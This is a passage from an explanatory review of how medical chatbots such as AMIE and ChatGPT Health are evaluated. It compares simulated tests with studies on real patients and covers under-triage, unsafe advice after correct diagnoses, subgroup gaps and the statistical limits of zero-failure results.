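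- to correct AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future

Two of these remarks concerned emergencies, so AMIE may not have covered everything a cautious doctor would, even though supervisors stopped no chats. Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) reports that the study has since appeared in *The Lancet*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats.

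Eight weeks later, three doctors used each patient's medical records to decide on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 56% of cases and somewhere on the list in 90%. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's list was partly being checked against another doctor's judgement. Physicians who did not know the source of each plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians'. But the clinicians had met the patient and could read AMIE's transcript. Neither the clinicians nor the patients saw AMIE's plan, so the study did not test what would happen if patients followed it.

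Clinic staff had already ruled out patients who needed emergency care, so Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether AMIE would safely send a real patient to an emergency department. The study also excluded pregnant patients and those seeking help with their mental health. Even so, two patients turned out during the chat to have a concern related to pregnancy or mental health, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for their visit.

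Patients tended to rate AMIE lower than actors had in the earlier studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Patients who distrust it may withhold a sensitive fact, which an actor following a script has no reason to do.

### A trial that measured patients' health

The largest randomised trial described here tested a tool for clinicians, so it provides little evidence about how patients would manage alone with a chatbot. Its results were also inconclusive. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are trained practitioners but not physicians, to work with or without a language model that reviewed their notes and gave advice. The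 officers made the final decisions.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not establish a benefit, though it makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

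The officers with the model had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and they were also more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan. These gains did not measurably improve patients' health within two weeks. Many of the patients probably had illnesses that would have cleared up under either plan. Scoring only the diagnosis in a simulation would have made the same change look like a clear success.

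Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the model. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the model's most serious warnings, and considered 42 of them (about 4%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers could ignore such advice, but a patient at home may not recognise that it is unsafe.

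### Missed emergencies

An accuracy score can hide serious failures because every case usually counts equally. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have an emergency, and a model misses 10 of these emergencies but diagnoses everyone else correctly. Its accuracy is 99%, although it has missed half of the emergencies.

Yang and Wu suggest a separate measure, the rate of unsafe premature decisions:

unsafe rate = wrong diagnoses made on incomplete evidence / all cases with incomplete evidence

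When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 23 such diagnoses in 150 cases (15%). This measure penalises haste, but it counts a missed cold the same as a missed stroke.

A more direct measure is under-triage, or advising less urgent care than the patient needs. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* and *Large language models for late-life depression* compared general chatbots. All three studies used written cases rather than real patients.

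| Chatbot | Cases | Answers | Under-triage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis | 64 | 51.6 |
| ChatGPT Health | Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta | 128 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | High-risk respiratory questions | 50 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High-risk respiratory questions | 50 | 16.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | High-risk respiratory questions | 50 | 22.0 |
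| ChatGPT | Depression in older people | 90 | 10.0 |
| Gemini | Depression in older people | 90 | 15.6 |
| Doubao | Depression in older people | 90 | 22.2 |

The 51.6% figure comes from only two conditions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so it does not mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The service recognised every textbook emergency in the test but did worse when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. In the asthma case, its response identified a rise in carbon dioxide, a sign that the patient was tiring, but then cited the patient's ability to still speak in full sentences.

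Tools in actual use have had somewhat lower rates of under-triage. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage in 2% to 17.2% of assessments, and none of the studies reported serious harm caused by the tools. But the studies defined under-triage differently, and the lowest rate may come from counting only potentially harmful errors.

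### Unsafe advice after a correct diagnosis

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill without hospital treatment. In some answers, ChatGPT Health correctly identified it as early or mild but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A grader that checked only the diagnosis against the record would have marked these answers correct.

Medicines are another common source of such errors. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated online consultations. A separate program checked each treatment plan for wrong doses, dangerous drug combinations and drugs unsuitable for that patient. Many consultations with a correct diagnosis still had faulty medication plans. The models generally did worst when the patient asked follow-up questions about the treatment, a stage that most simulators leave out.

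Few studies report how often advice is unsafe after a correct diagnosis. The closest figures include answers whether or not the diagnosis was right. In the respiratory test, reviewers found major safety errors in 8% to 22% of high-risk answers, depending on the chatbot. The range for depression in older people was 5.6% to 16.7%.

### Needless care and false reassurance

No published study seems to report how often a conversational model would order needless tests for real patients. The closest evidence is from the Boston clinic, where physicians rated AMIE's plans as significantly less practical and less cost-effective than the clinicians' plans. Brodeur and colleagues think this is partly because AMIE could not examine patients or read their records. It had to consider more diseases, which can lead to more tests.

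Over-triage, or advising more urgent care than necessary, is better documented. For conditions that patients could safely monitor at home, ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor's appointment in 64.8% of its answers but never an emergency department visit. The systematic review reports over-triage rates of 8% to 29% for primary care tools. In one study it covers, 60% of users who received overly urgent advice intended to follow it.

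False reassurance is harder to measure, because researchers would have to follow the people who stayed at home. None of these studies gives a rate for it, but several results suggest how it could happen. Advice is safer if it includes "safety-netting", telling patients which changes should make them seek help. In the depression test, 27% to 50% of the relevant answers lacked complete safety-netting.

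Normal test results can also be misleading. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT Health. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 answers when the description contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results, which had no bearing on the danger.

A model's confidence does not reliably indicate whether its diagnosis is right. In the Boston study, AMIE's confidence rose during conversations, but its diagnoses were no more likely to be right when its confidence was higher.

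### Differences between groups of patients

An average score can also hide poor performance for particular groups. In the ChatGPT Health test, under-triage occurred in 17.0% of answers for Black patients and 14.3% of answers for white patients, although the cases were otherwise identical. The difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients, so they neither establish bias nor rule it out.

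In a fully simulated test, Tu and colleagues found that AMIE diagnosed less accurately when the patient had poor English, but none of the studies with people compared safety across languages. The Boston study accepted only patients whose records listed English as their primary language. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but 51% of the participants were under 50.

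Leaving people out in this way makes the results less informative about those who may find a chatbot hardest to use. One remedy is to test on messages from an underserved population. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

### Harms that cannot appear in a text simulation

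Text simulations leave out some events that can harm patients, such as a doctor missing a finding on physical examination. The simulator supplies what another doctor found, so nobody has to press on the right part of the abdomen, and nobody notices an unexpected rash while doing so. Video could supply some of this information, but the live video consultations reported in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) were also simulated.

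Simulated patients also stay until the end and never have to act on the advice. If the model tells the man with chest pain to go to hospital, but he decides to wait until morning because he has nobody to look after his children, a simulator would still record a safe consultation. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study of a triage tool from the COVID-19 period, in which 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies had no emergency department visit within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered, but correct advice does not guarantee that a patient will receive care.

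The third gap is what happens to patients after the diagnosis. A patient may escape harm from a wrong diagnosis by returning two days later, when the doctor reconsiders it, or may benefit little from a right one because the treatment fails. Simulators can include return visits, and *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE with 21 physicians on 100 scenarios with several visits. But whoever writes a scenario decides in advance how the illness will develop, so an unexpected reaction to a drug can occur only if the writer thought of it.

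### What zero failures can prove

Rare disasters are difficult to rule out even with a large set of cases. If a model fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that n independent cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 1,000 independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, so the true rate could still be as high as that. A service with that rate would have 3,000 failures in a million consultations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 independent cases without a failure.

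The limit is much weaker for any particular kind of emergency. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases are heart attacks and the model recognises all of them, it could still miss up to 14% of heart attacks. By the same formula, the Boston study had no safety stops in 100 chats, but the true rate could still be about 3%, even among patients who had already passed the clinic's screening.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the patients who will use the system. Simulated cases often meet neither assumption. ChatGPT Health's 128 safe answers to textbook emergencies covered four conditions, with variations in details such as the patient's race and sex, so they are stronger evidence about those conditions than about emergencies in general. Running the same case repeatedly has a similar weakness, since Bean and colleagues' simulated users usually all succeeded or all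 failed on a given scenario.

Sample size also limits trials with real patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths, over ten times as many as they enrolled.

### The argument for simulating first

Supporters of simulation can reply that it finds dangerous failures before any patient is involved. Testing an unproven chatbot on people with ketoacidosis would be unethical, because it might send some of them home. A simulator can present the same emergency hundreds of times and change one detail at a time. Ramaswamy and colleagues used this approach to find that, in borderline cases, comments from family or friends playing down the symptoms made ChatGPT Health change its recommendation in 13.3% of answers instead of 3.3%. That effect would have been hard to isolate in an observational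 study in a clinic.

Developers already use simulations in this way. Google refined AMIE's instructions with simulated patients before the Boston study. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, built simulated patients specifically to look for risks. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* measured under-triage of urgent cases separately, which keeps it from being hidden by many mild cases.

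This is a strong argument for using simulation early, but a good result is not enough to show that a model is safe. If a model sends a simulated patient with ketoacidosis home, its developers should fix that fault before anyone relies on it. Passing, however, shows only that the model can handle the cases its testers thought to include. Failures also need checking, because the test itself may have caused some of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose a single level of urgency, whereas in an ordinary conversation it might have asked a question or explained when to go to hospital sooner.

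### From simulation to ordinary use

A sensible order of evidence exposes patients to risk only after cheaper and safer tests have found the obvious faults:

1. **Simulation.** Developers test many cases, with extra emergencies and difficult patients, and report missed emergencies and unsafe advice separately from diagnostic accuracy.
2. **Actors and members of the public.** Actors allow a fair comparison with doctors, and untrained users reveal whether people can describe a problem and understand the advice. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic conditions only once models succeed at this stage.
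3. **Supervised use with patients.** A clinician can step in before bad advice causes harm. Brodeur and colleagues began with ten patients, then paused to review every transcript before continuing.
4. **Randomised trials.** Researchers compare patients' health with and without the system, and follow them for long enough to detect delayed diagnoses and needless treatment.
5. **Monitoring after release.** Developers look for harms too rare for a trial and repeat the earlier tests when they change the model.

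Physicians can supervise less closely as evidence accumulates. In Boston, a physician watched each chat in full, which would be too expensive for a service with millions of users. Brodeur and colleagues describe a less demanding arrangement at the health company Alan, where a physician must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. That delay may be acceptable when a patient asks about a rash, but too long when a patient is having a stroke.

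Monitoring after release is still rare. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* reports that systematic reviews consistently identify its absence as a critical gap. Monitoring matters partly because models change quickly. During the Boston study, Google replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one after 50 patients.

Consumer products can reach the public before independent safety results are published. ChatGPT Health already had millions of users when Ramaswamy and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, although OpenAI's own tests had included emergency triage. They argue that outside testers should at least confirm that such products are safe in emergencies before wide release, and that the products may need a safety evaluation like the one for medical devices. Bean and colleagues want regulators to consider tests with human users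 as a basis for approving these systems.

In the United States and the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A company may therefore be able to keep its chatbot outside the strictest requirements by stating that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that, despite such disclaimers, people use these chatbots to decide how urgently they need care.
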